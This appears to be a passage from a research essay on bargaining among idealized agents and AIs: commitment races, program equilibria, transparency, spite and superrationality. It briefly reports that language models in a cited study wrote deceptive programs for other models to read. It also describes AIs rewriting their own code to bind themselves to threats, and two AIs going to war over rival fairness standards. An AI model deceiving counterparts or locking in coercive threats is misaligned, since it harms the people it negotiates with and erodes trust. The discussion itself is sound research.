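The process could also ignore wishes for other people to suffer. Yudkowsky's fallback, which drops the parts of people that wouldn't care about others if they had unchecked power, would exclude many such wishes. Cederborg doubts that any list of forbidden wishes could be complete. For example, someone might want heretics to live under particular conditions without mentioning suffering, and might sincerely think this would make the universe a little better.

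Cederborg prefers to give people control over other people's wishes about them. In his modified parliament, a preference about a man called Steve counts only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of the AI counting it. The fanatics' delegates would then have no punishment to vote for and nothing to trade away. He thinks any safe design needs some protection like this, but that it is far from enough.

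Someone would also have to decide which preferences are about Steve. If Steve plays the drums and Alice wants a quiet street, her wish might be about Steve or about the street. If it counts as being about Steve, he can veto it and drum all night. But if calling it a wish about the street removes his veto, a fanatic might avoid a veto in the same way, by describing his own wish as being about the neighbourhood.

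Other defenders of the parliament think the danger is small. They expect true fanatics to be rare, and doubt that anyone would still want eternal punishment after learning more and reflecting. If one person in 10,000 still wanted it, and hell were 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the baseline in the table would be 0.99, which leaves the fanatics little to bargain with. One commenter suggests that evolution may have left us able to suffer far more than we can enjoy, and that future minds needn't share this imbalance. If hell were only as bad as a good future is good, the baseline would fall only to 0.98 even if 1% of people were fanatics.

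Some evidence suggests that spite isn't rare. In a survey cited in the discussion, more than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and more than 20% agreed that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two. But nobody knows how many would still say so after extrapolation.

Another commenter argued that nobody should gain by proposing to hurt others, because a well-designed process shouldn't reward threats. But Cederborg's fanatics aren't making a threat, since they would vote for the punishment even if nobody could predict their votes or respond to them. Their wish therefore passes the earlier test for sincerity, and it would remain even if the process removed all strategic thinking.

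### Cruelty in program games

The same problem arises in a program game, even though it has no random dictator. Suppose 100 parties each control a hundredth of the world's resources, one of them is cruel, and Yudkowsky's payoffs scale with the fraction of resources put to each use. If everyone does as they like, each of the other 99 parties gains 0.99 from the shares they control together and loses 1 from the cruel party's share, for a total of −0.01, the same as in the lottery.

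Alice's security level is lower still. If the other 99 parties turned their shares against her, she would lose 99 and get 0.01 from her own share, for a total of −98.99. Since 0 is above that, the folk theorem allows a program equilibrium in which the cruel party takes everything and the others get 0. There may also be one in which nobody suffers, since the other 99 can threaten the cruel party in return. But the threat works only if he minds being hurt more than he wants to hurt others, which may not be true of some fanatics.

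Mutual inspection could help a cruel party. When an ordinary person makes a terrible threat, Alice can hope that he is bluffing or that he would give up the threat if she ignored it. If she can read the cruel party's program and the wishes behind it, she can see that he means it. Her policy of sometimes refusing greedy demands would not deter him, because it deters only people who make them for profit.

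Rules designed to resist threats have the same limitation. In the earlier ROSE value example, Bob got 41 and Alice got 39 with or without his destructive button, because pressing it did him no good. If he enjoyed pressing it enough to add 20 to his own payoff, his ROSE value would rise to 61 and hers would fall to 19.

The extrapolation process could remove the button, which would leave cruel parties with nothing to bargain with. But then, before the parties submitted any programs, the designers would have to decide which actions count as hurting someone.

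## Whether it matters who commits first

In every program game so far, the parties have submitted their programs at the same time. Timing makes a large difference in the division game. If Alice submits a program that always names 9 and Bob reads it before he writes his own, he can take 1 or get nothing. Bob can put Alice in the same position by going first.

An extrapolation process could collect everyone's programs together, but this may not be enough to ensure that nobody has to go first, because a party that can predict the others doesn't need to read their programs.

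### Bullies and cowards

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how they came to face those options. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. If two of them play Chicken and one throws their steering wheel out of the window, the other swerves, so each wants to throw theirs out first.

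In what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race, each person gains by committing before learning what the others have done, because a person who learns of another's commitment will yield to it. But committing early means committing before having thought much. Everyone would do better if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing slightly sooner than the rest.

In his main example, two AIs each decide early on to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up at war. The two standards gave similar tariffs in the earlier negotiation, so anyone who could still reconsider would hardly go to war over the difference.

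People rarely get into this kind of trouble, partly because they are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't make herself do it. An AI could make itself carry out a threat by changing its own code. Idealized parties may be more like the AI, since they are better than we are at changing themselves and mutual inspection would let the others confirm the change. Kokotajlo is tentative about all this, though, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

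### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni gives a simpler case in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs a while to check what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before either sees the other's demand.

Conditional commitments may not fix this. Each AI could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that the other AI could exploit this escape clause by demanding a lot, so each may prefer to leave the clause out.

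A small calculation with the division game shows how the danger depends on the size of the demand. Suppose each party either locks in a demand for 6 immediately or waits. A party that waits takes 4 if the other has locked in, and if both wait, they get 5 each. If both lock in, they get nothing. When the other party locks in with probability q,

locking in is worth 6(1 − q), and

waiting is worth 4q + 5(1 − q).

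Committing and not committing have the same expected payoff when the other party commits with probability q = 1/5. If both commit with this probability, they clash 4% of the time and average 4.8 each, slightly less than they would get if neither could commit. If the demand is for 9 instead of 6, q rises to 4/5, and they clash 64% of the time and average 1.8 each.

### Order without a clock

Now suppose that the process puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms, gives them as long as they like, and opens their programs together. Their reasoning might go as follows:

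1. Alice thinks about Bob and concludes that he will name 9 whatever she does, so she plans to name 1.
2. Bob foresees that she will reason this way, so he names 9.
3. Alice notices that thinking about Bob is about to cost her most of the continent. She stops thinking about him and settles on 9.
4. Bob notices that she might do this, and that working out his reply could lead him to back down. He also stops thinking and stays with 9.

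If they stop at step 2, Bob gets 9 and Alice gets 1, although they submitted their programs at the same time. Bob went first in the sense that Alice adjusted her number to his and he didn't adjust his to hers. If they continue to step 4, both get nothing.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* explicitly uses "first" and "later" to describe how much each party has learned about the other when it makes up its mind, with clock time only as a metaphor. Martín Soto makes the same point in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Even without a full simulation of the other party, a rough guess about how they think, or some elementary game theory, may be enough to make you yield. So extra thinking time doesn't obviously help. If the process gave Alice a thousand years, she might still decide in the first minute not to think about Bob.

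A reader objected to Soto that neither party really decides first, because each is a fixed computation that only discovers, by thinking, what it was always going to do. Soto agreed that there is already a fact about what each will do, but replied that neither knows it yet. If Alice believes that being stubborn makes Bob more likely to yield, she has a reason to be stubborn. If she thought his choice had nothing to do with hers, there would be no race to commit first. Unfortunately, idealized parties who can predict one another have good grounds for thinking their choices are connected.

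DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining drops the assumption that parties choose programs simultaneously. Before they settle on complete programs, they can make partial commitments, such as never accepting less than half, and decide what to find out. DiGiovanni suggests that Alice might refuse to look at Bob's commitments until she can commit to a sophisticated program of her own. Bob then has no reason to rush to commit to a high demand, since she won't see it in time to give in. But Bob can also refuse to look at Alice's commitments, and the two can still end up making incompatible demands.

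### Refusing to reward the first move

In a comment replying to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races only happen between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. His policy is to sometimes refuse unfair demands, no matter how early they were made, so nobody gains by making one early.

That should deter anyone who knows his policy. In an exchange beneath *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni objects that Bob may have committed himself before learning the policy. Suppose Alice refuses all unfair demands, and Bob has to choose between demanding 5 and demanding 9 before he knows anything about her. If he believes that a fraction y of people give in, he expects 9y from demanding 9, which is more than 5 if y is more than 5/9. His estimate might be right for people in general, but Alice would still refuse, and both would get nothing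 even though her policy and his bet were sensible.

Parfit told a story with the same moral in 1984. Two people share an island, and each can see what the other is like. One becomes a person who always carries out threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave gets free by becoming a person who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the bomber briefly forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, and the bomber blows them both up. Ignoring threats only protects you from people who have your policy in mind, and a person racing to commit has a reason not to find out what your policy is.

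Another commenter pointed out that, just as Alice's policy punishes Bob for demanding more than she thinks is fair in the hope that he will adapt, Bob could adopt a policy that punishes her for having that standard of fairness, in the hope that she will. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward attempts to be one step more sophisticated than they are. The commenter accepted that they could behave this way, but asked why most of them would.

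Yudkowsky claimed less than his first comment suggests. A reader who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 complained that nobody knew how to turn Yudkowsky's advice about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

His reply is more convincing for idealized parties than for AIs that meet by chance. If everyone learns everyone else's policy before anyone can commit, Bob can't commit based on a wrong guess about Alice's policy. But this requires the parties to stay uncommitted until they have learned each other's policies, and a party who expects that learning more would make her give in would rather commit first.

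### Yielding part of the way

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences wouldn't have to hurry to commit. Each has to commit before looking at the other's commitment, but it can think for as long as it likes before looking. Simple agents that seem to win by being stubborn, such as a rock with a demand written on it, have no real power of their own.

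The parties might still make demands that overlap, so the post proposes that they commit to yielding partially. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers another, but they shrink at each step and leave both parties with 47%. The second punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, Bob could demand 70% in case Alice gave in, and he would still get 49% if she didn't.

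The post only works through the case of 51%, but you can solve the same rule for any two demands. If Alice demands a percent, Bob demands b percent, and the demands total at least 100, then

Alice gets 200 − a − 2b, and Bob gets 200 − b − 2a,

as long as neither result is negative.

| Alice demands | Bob demands | Alice gets | Bob gets | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
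| 50% | 60% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | None |

DiGiovanni's two AIs would save something this way, but they would still lose most of the resource. If both demanded two thirds, they would lose all of it. The rule also does nothing to settle how they split the resource. Alice loses a point for every point she demands beyond what Bob leaves her, so her best reply to a demand for 60% is still 40%. She is still better off if Bob thinks she will be stubborn, so the race to commit first continues, though they lose less when their demands clash.

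The post's author soon lost confidence in the rest of the argument. One worry was that you might accidentally imagine the other party accurately enough to be influenced by them. A more serious worry was about making exceptions. Suppose you yield to a stubborn party only if it became stubborn before realizing that you would make this exception. You do better against such parties, and you don't seem to encourage anyone to become one. But if all sensible people make this exception, stubbornness benefits anyone who hasn't thought about it, and the race to commit first resumes. A reader suggested that you can still discourage people from becoming stubborn by refusing their demands. The author was unsure whether this could work, because your refusal would have to influence people who never thought about you.

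### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal lets people commit early but gives them a chance to take it back. It needs a trusted record of who committed when, and it works like this:

1. Every commitment has a waiting period, say one minute, before it binds.
2. Before the minute is up, you submit a sealed decision to keep or cancel your commitment. Nobody sees the decision until the commitment binds.
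3. Your decision can depend on somebody else's only if your commitment binds after theirs.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight in Chicken, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. Normally they would crash, but here Bob has most of a minute to notice the clash. Because he committed second, he can submit "if Alice keeps her commitment, I cancel mine". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves.

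A fourth rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, so they can look for something better than this hasty result. Suppose going straight is worth 10 to her and swerving −20 to him. He could offer that, if she stops her car, he will stop his too, announce that she is the braver driver and pay her 1. She then gets 11 and he gets −1.

The proposal's author thinks the hardest part would be stopping people from making commitments outside the negotiation. An extrapolation process has an advantage here because it runs the whole negotiation and could refuse to act on any outside commitment. But it would also control who commits first. If Alice's model finishes a second before Bob's, that may only be because the computer started it sooner. The process could toss a coin to decide who commits first, which would at least give them equal chances.

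The protocol also relies on Bob to back down, but he doesn't have to. He could keep his commitment in the hope that Alice gets scared, or because he thinks people shouldn't benefit from committing a second earlier. If he follows Yudkowsky's advice, he sometimes refuses to back down, and then they crash despite the delay.

### Deciding before you know anything

Some people hope that a different way of making decisions would avoid the race altogether. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being a person who pays is worth

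½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450.

After you see heads, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, and that policy covers how to respond to whatever it might learn later.

When an updateless Alice learns that Bob has committed to 9, she gives in only if a policy of giving in looked good from the start. Soto argues that this moves the problem into her prior beliefs, the ones she had before learning anything. In the earlier calculation, locking in a demand for 6 was better than waiting if the other party had less than a one in five chance of locking in. If Alice and Bob both start out thinking the chance is one in ten, both lock in and both get nothing. Giving them identical prior beliefs doesn't help if they both believe that other people usually wait.

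Soto thinks every policy involves a trade-off. If you let your action depend on what you learn about the other party, you can avoid crashes, but the other party can exploit you. If you don't, they can't exploit you in this way, but you may crash. How to balance these risks depends on what you think other people are like, and you have to decide before you find out.

Yudkowsky answered that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his point was about whether an agent's actions should depend on the information, a question that parties with different priors will answer differently. He also doubted that greater intelligence would settle the matter. Getting smarter helps you beat a human at Go, he argued, but not a copy of yourself that has improved just as much. He thought smarter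 parties would find better ways both to cooperate and to get a slightly larger share for themselves.

Another reader proposed a rule of ignoring what you observe but always acting on what you work out by thinking, so that you never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The reader accepted that this rule would sometimes lose you something. Soto replied that the line between observing and working things out is not clear, and that you would be giving up an advantage that others might keep. You could safely follow the rule if you were sure that everyone else would, so people would have to coordinate on it first.

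A third reader thought the trouble had little to do with updatelessness, and that a theory of how one agent should decide can't also settle what happens when several agents want different things. Soto largely agreed, but thought practical measures might still shrink the problem to almost nothing. For example, most thinking about other people is probably safe, and parties who expect this will be less afraid to do it.

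### What the process could enforce

An extrapolation process has more control over its parties than any court or treaty has over countries. It could make them submit programs simultaneously, give them equal time to think, or forbid them from committing early. Each of these rules would help some people at the expense of others, even though it sounds neutral.

Simultaneous submission stops Bob from reading Alice's finished program before he writes his own, but not from predicting it, so it favours people whom everyone already expects to be stubborn. It can also reverse the advantage of making the first offer. In Rubinstein's model, where parties take turns making offers, the party who makes the first offer gets about 53% if each party's share loses 10% of its value with every round of delay. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both parties publicly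 and simultaneously commit to a share before each round. If commitments cost almost nothing, but slightly more for larger shares, the party who makes the first offer instead gets about 47%.

To give everyone equal time, the designers would have to decide what to measure. A practised negotiator gets further in the same number of seconds, or steps of computation, than someone who has never haggled. The designers could instead limit how many steps ahead people reason, so that Alice may think about Bob but not about what Bob thinks of her. If they stop after the first step of the earlier exchange, Alice backs down. The limit would therefore favour whichever party looks more stubborn at first.

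A ban on early commitment would give people time to learn before they bind themselves. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Suppose the continent is again worth four times as much to one party as to the other, but neither knows yet which of them values it more. Giving all of it to the party who values it more is better for each of them on average than an even split, so both would sign that deal now. Once they know, the party who values the land less would refuse, so a ban protects that party but leaves the other with half the continent instead of all of it.

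The extrapolation process could also control the order in which people think about things. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent might put off thinking about potential adversaries until it has worked out good principles for bargaining. The process could require this of everyone by having them choose their standards of fairness before it shows them anything about each other. Nobody could then choose a standard in response to a threat, but people could still choose different standards, as the two AIs did when they went to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

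Any rule about commitments also needs a definition of a commitment. If Alice is the kind of person who would rather lose everything than be cheated, she doesn't need to bind herself to anything. A ban on commitments that didn't cover character would stop calm people from making threats that angry people could still make by nature.

People could also race to commit long before the process starts. Someone who expects to be modelled could spend years beforehand becoming a person who never accepts less than seven tenths. The designers could model everyone as they were before the project became known. That would remove the reason to practise being stubborn, but it would favour people who were already stubborn and ignore any sincere changes since.

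## Whether idealized people could be read, and would choose alike

Rules about commitment matter only if people can read or predict each other. Two copies of DupocBot can do this easily, because the program is only a few lines long and always finishes running. But an idealized person is a detailed model of a human mind with decades of extra learning, and there may be no way to describe how she decides that is shorter than the model itself.

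People who can't read each other might still cooperate if they reason alike, because each could expect the others to reach the same conclusion. People who reason alike could therefore need to read each other less, but only if better-informed people would choose the same policies.

### What Alice would have to prove about Bob

If Alice uses DupocBot, it needs a proof that Bob's program, given hers as input, finishes and returns "cooperate". When Bob's program is his whole idealized mind, the proof has to start from an exact definition of that mind and show what he decides. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a hard-to-interpret program, such as a large neural network, will do. A simulated mind is unlikely to be easier. The extrapolation process could make Bob finish by giving him a deadline and a default action, but Alice would still need a proof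 of what he decides before the deadline.

She could run his program instead, which works even if nobody understands it, but this takes a lot of computation. Oesterheld's simulating program takes 100 runs on average if it cooperates unprompted 1% of the time. If each run includes the fifty years of growing up in Yudkowsky's ideal, a single decision takes 5,000 simulated years.

An easier solution is for each person to choose a short program to act for them. Bob can choose his in a way that nobody else could follow, as long as the process then carries out whatever the program returns. Alice only has to read the program, just as you can trust a speed limiter without knowing anything about the driver. This seems to address most of the worry about enforcement, provided Bob can't take the decision back.

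It doesn't tell Alice which program Bob will choose, so in the division game she still has to guess whether his program will ask for 6. Helpfully, her ignorance also removes his reason to race to commit, since people do that because they expect others to foresee their stubbornness and give in.

### What a summary has to reveal

The process could also give Alice a summary of Bob's policy. A small calculation shows how good it has to be. Suppose the summary is a forecast of whether Bob will cooperate, it is right with probability a whatever he does, and Alice copies it. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, Bob gets 2a on average by cooperating and 3(1 − a) + a by defecting. Cooperating is better for him if

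2a > 3 − 2a, or a > 3/4.

Even a detailed summary of Bob's childhood, languages and taste in music wouldn't let Alice make her cooperation depend on his, because it would stay the same if he replaced a cooperative program with one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues say that a party has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that takes any action it likes without changing what the other party sees. They prove that if both parties can do this, and neither randomizes over programs, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

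Testing has a similar weakness. If Alice knows only how Bob's program behaved in a set of test cases, Bob can submit a program that behaves well in those cases and defects in all others. Tests deter this only if his program can't distinguish them from the real decision. Idealized parties know everything the AI knows, so they would probably recognize a test unless the process hid it from them.

A reader may not understand a policy even with its full text. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote programs for each other to read, and some of their strategies were deceptive, though others were cooperative.

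### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how much information programs have about their opponents. They used the same eight programs as in their population simulations. Instead of the opponent's text, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with meets a threshold, called the program's caution.

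Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half answers. The researchers blurred the opponent's identity in two ways, making it hard to distinguish either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code. They raised transparency in steps of 0.01, calculated the equilibria at each step, and repeated the population simulations.

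| Caution | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the lowest levels of transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. With a caution of 0.8 and confusion between similar behaviours, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle between programs and both parties cooperate about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

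Programs that require certainty before cooperating need full transparency, because anything less leaves some chance that the opponent always defects. Programs that don't require certainty can cooperate on partial information, but a DupocBot that does so loses its guarantee against exploitation, since its opponent may be one it wouldn't have cooperated with under full transparency.

The thresholds depend on the open question about proof lengths that also affects PrudentBot. If that question is resolved the other way, full cooperation still appears and spreads at high transparency, but some cautious programs can also cooperate in separate ranges at low transparency. A bigger limitation is that there are only eight programs. Removing half the uncertainty leaves about three candidates out of eight, but about a thousand out of a million.

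So we can infer little about people from the exact numbers, but it is encouraging that cooperation doesn't require perfect reading. The case would be stronger if the thresholds stayed well below 1 with thousands of programs, or with neural networks in place of short programs. It would be weaker if small changes to a network could reverse its decision without showing up in any summary.

### Many parties

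Small reading errors matter more in large groups. Suppose 100 parties all want to cooperate, and each cooperates only if the other 99 seem willing. If Alice has an independent 1% chance of misreading each of them, she reads all 99 correctly only 37% of the time. She could tolerate a few apparent defectors, but then a few real ones could take advantage of her.

Simulation also becomes harder with three parties. If each uses Oesterheld's program and tries to run both of the others, every run starts almost two more on average. When ε is 0.01, the tenth level alone has over 900 runs on average, and the chance that the process ever finishes is about 1%.

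Simulating one of the others at random avoids this explosion but can leave a party unsure whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. The third party, Alice, can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If she simulates Bob and sees him defect, he may have defected unprovoked, or he may be punishing Carol because she defected in his simulation of her.

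Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive:

1. Every program gets the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. It counts how many come before the first number below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately.
3. Otherwise it runs everyone's program, including its own, on shorter versions of the list. These runs have fewer steps left, so the process finishes with probability 1.
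4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and punishes whoever defected first.

If ε is 0.01, the count averages 99. A program that stores its results instead of recalculating them therefore needs about 99 runs per party, or roughly 800 billion runs for eight billion people. That might be feasible if people had chosen short programs to act for them, but it would be much less feasible if each run simulated a whole mind.

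If these programs share a list, they can sustain any payoffs that a shared lottery could produce, as long as each party gets more than its security level. Without the list, they sometimes can't. Suppose three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless two pirates have hired lawyers, in which case all three get 9.

Suppose the first pirate runs off three quarters of the time. When the others simulate him with their own separate random numbers, each sees him run off at most three quarters of the time. They hire lawyers when they see this, and otherwise cooperate. Both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases, which leaves him with 9. In the other 7/16 he averages 13, since he gets 14 if he actually runs off and 10 if he doesn't. Overall he averages

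9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. The others could respond by running off with the gold themselves, but he would still average about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared random numbers.

The parties don't need shared random numbers if each one's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, as it is for Alice, Bob and Carol. By defecting, Bob gains 5 but risks losing 6, because Alice can take 3 from him and Carol can stop giving him 3. Alice and Carol each notice with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so Bob loses on average by defecting if ε is below 1/6. In any case, an extrapolation process could easily give everyone the same random numbers.

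### Groups that leave together

A program equilibrium guarantees only that nobody gains by being the only one to switch programs. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) defines a stricter condition, in which no group of up to t parties can all gain by switching together. A program equilibrium satisfies this for t = 1. A milder condition exists for players who can talk but can't make binding commitments, whereas parties who submit programs can bind themselves.

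*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* by Johannes Treutlein has an example where the difference matters, given here with names added. Alice and Bob can each produce 3 for themselves, 2.5 each for Alice and Bob, or 2 each for all three people. Carol can produce 3 for herself or 0.5 each for Alice and Bob. If they work separately, each gets 3. Nash's rule gives Alice and Bob 4.33 each and Carol 5.67, so everyone gains.

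But if Alice and Bob both choose the second option, they get 5 each. They could submit programs that cooperate only with each other, and Carol's program could not punish them enough to bring them below 5. The agreement that gives them 5 each and Carol 3 is stable against every group, but it leaves her no better off than if nobody had cooperated.

Whether a stable agreement exists can depend on how the others would respond if some people left it. In another of Treutlein's examples, Alice and Bob get 5 each and Carol gets 15 if nobody cooperates. Alice and Bob can get 8 each by cooperating as a pair, which leaves Carol with 5. If Carol thinks that her refusal would mean nobody cooperates, she won't accept less than 15. Alice and Bob won't accept less than 8 each, so no agreement satisfies everyone. But Treutlein proves that when payoffs are sums of separate contributions, a stable agreement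 always exists if people who leave expect the others to form whichever alliances are worst for those who left, without making threats.

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) suggests that a group should worry only about responses that outsiders might rationally choose. That is less reassuring in a program game, because a program can commit someone to a punishment they would regret carrying out. Programs could therefore sustain either a large agreement or a majority that excludes everyone else. The process could refuse to act on agreements that exclude people, but this would give holdouts more bargaining power.

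### The argument from similar reasoning

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rational people could cooperate without reading each other at all. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes his argument that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, and he reasons like everyone else, it will lead everyone to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two such people, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. They get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both cooperate.

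Hofstadter didn't think his choice caused anyone else's. He called the argument "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal, at least among rational thinkers". About twenty years later, a mailing-list message titled *Superrationality* pointed out that his friends and colleagues mostly didn't accept the argument, which is one reason to doubt that claim. Idealized people might still converge, since his friends and colleagues hadn't been through an extrapolation process. But their reaction shows that intelligent people can hear the argument and not act on it.

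Similar reasoners don't always have to take the same action. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, imagines a trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a prize only if exactly one of them claims it. If they all claim it or all hold back, nobody wins. Their best common policy is for each to claim it with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one claim 38% of the time.

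The argument also gives an even split in the division game. If both parties are certain to name the same number, the best they can do is 5. If Bob's reasoning leads him to switch to a program that always names 9, as in Slepnev's objection, the same reasoning leads Alice to switch too, and both get nothing.

Some researchers expect thoughtful people to converge on norms in a similar way, and see moral philosophy as an informal early attempt to do so. Payor's lemma shows how this could work without an endless regress, if we replace "everyone cooperates" with "everyone follows the norm". People seem more likely to converge on a norm against entering homes without asking than on a rule about fashion. But the lemma works equally well for any norm that people agree to test, so it can't explain why they would all pick the same one.

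### The same reasoning with different values

Similar reasoning helps less when people want different things. In Demski's pub example, if both friends decide to go to their own favourite, they end up in different pubs and get 2 each. They also miss each other if each goes to the other's favourite. Choosing the pub by a shared coin toss gives them 15 each on average, and it looks fair because their positions are symmetric.

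In the tariff negotiation, the two parties' positions don't match. If the EU thinks that any party reasoning as it does will adopt the same bargaining rule, it should choose Nash's rule, which it prefers. By the same reasoning, the country should choose ROSE. The same method leads them to different rules because their preferences differ.

Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* formalizes cooperation between people in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but reason alike, so each person's decision to compromise is evidence that the others will compromise too. In the model's equilibrium, every action that a person might take must be their best option, given what taking it would suggest about everyone else.

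Treutlein proves that an outcome can be an equilibrium of this kind whenever it is at least as good for everyone as some ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the division game, both parties naming 10 is a Nash equilibrium in which they get nothing, so every outcome qualifies, including all eleven efficient splits and the wasteful outcome in which both name 2. As with the folk theorem, something else must determine which outcome the parties reach.

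One of Treutlein's examples shows the choice that remains. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and they live in separate places. Each unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so y units spent on it in one place are worth √(2y) to him. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

To avoid waste, they should spend the same amount, x, on Bob's goal in each place and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 15 − 2x and Bob gets 2√(2x).

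| Each spends on Bob's goal | Alice gets | Bob gets | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 | Only Alice |
| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 | Both, under Nash's rule |
| 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 | Only Bob |

Every amount between 1.25 and 2.5 is efficient and better for both than acting alone. Choosing one means deciding how many of Alice's points one of Bob's is worth, anywhere from 1.58 to 2.24. The parties need to use the same figure to get an efficient result, but they can't determine which figure to use just by reasoning alike.

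In this case, a disagreement about the figure wastes surprisingly little. If Alice spends only 1.25 on Bob's goal while he spends 2.5 on it, Alice gets 11.25 and Bob gets 3.82, just short of the 3.87 that is the most he could have had without taking anything from her. The danger from different standards therefore depends on the conflict. In the division game, a small mismatch can leave both with nothing, whereas people who each control their own resources can disagree about fairness and still gain from cooperating.

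One way to choose the figure is to put everyone's preferences on a common scale and add them up. Treutlein shows that a popular version of this method, which gives every party's payoffs the same variance, can recommend a plan that leaves one person 1 unit worse off and another 3 units better off than without cooperation, so the first person has no reason to take part. Bargaining rules that guarantee everyone a gain avoid this problem, but they differ in how they treat shared goals. If two of three parties want the same thing, Nash's rule gives their goal two thirds of the benefit of cooperating, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it half.

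The parties also need a disagreement outcome. This could be what happens if everyone pursues their own goals, or what happens if everyone chooses their fallback to strengthen their bargaining position. Treutlein shows that a compromise based on the second can leave someone worse off than no cooperation and still be an equilibrium among similar reasoners.

Treutlein thinks that bargainers are most likely to converge on Nash's rule, because it is simple, follows from plausible principles and has the most support from models of bargaining. As rough evidence, searches for academic work on Nash's rule returned more than ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, though Treutlein concedes that this may partly be because Nash published first. Idealized people would know the same literature, so the rule might stand out to them too, but each would also know exactly how much they would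 get under another rule.

Doubts about the others also make compromise less attractive. In one of Treutlein's cases, people hold one of two sets of values, both with diminishing returns. Compromise raises their payoffs by 41% if they expect half of the others to hold the opposing values, by about 5% if they expect a quarter to, and by 0.6% if they expect a tenth to. Doubt about whether the others reason alike has a similar effect. Mutual inspection could remove much of this doubt, so even similar reasoners would benefit from being able to read each other.

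Researchers could look for convergence by giving copies of one AI model different goals and the same information, then asking each copy separately for a bargaining rule. Agreement in symmetric games would be weak evidence, since symmetry already points to an even split. The evidence would be much stronger if the copies chose the same rule in lopsided conflicts, including when another rule would have served their own goals better. If models with different training also agreed, the result would be harder to attribute to their training texts. If each copy instead defended the rule that suited its goal, even after hearing every argument, there would be much less reason to hope that idealized people would choose alike.
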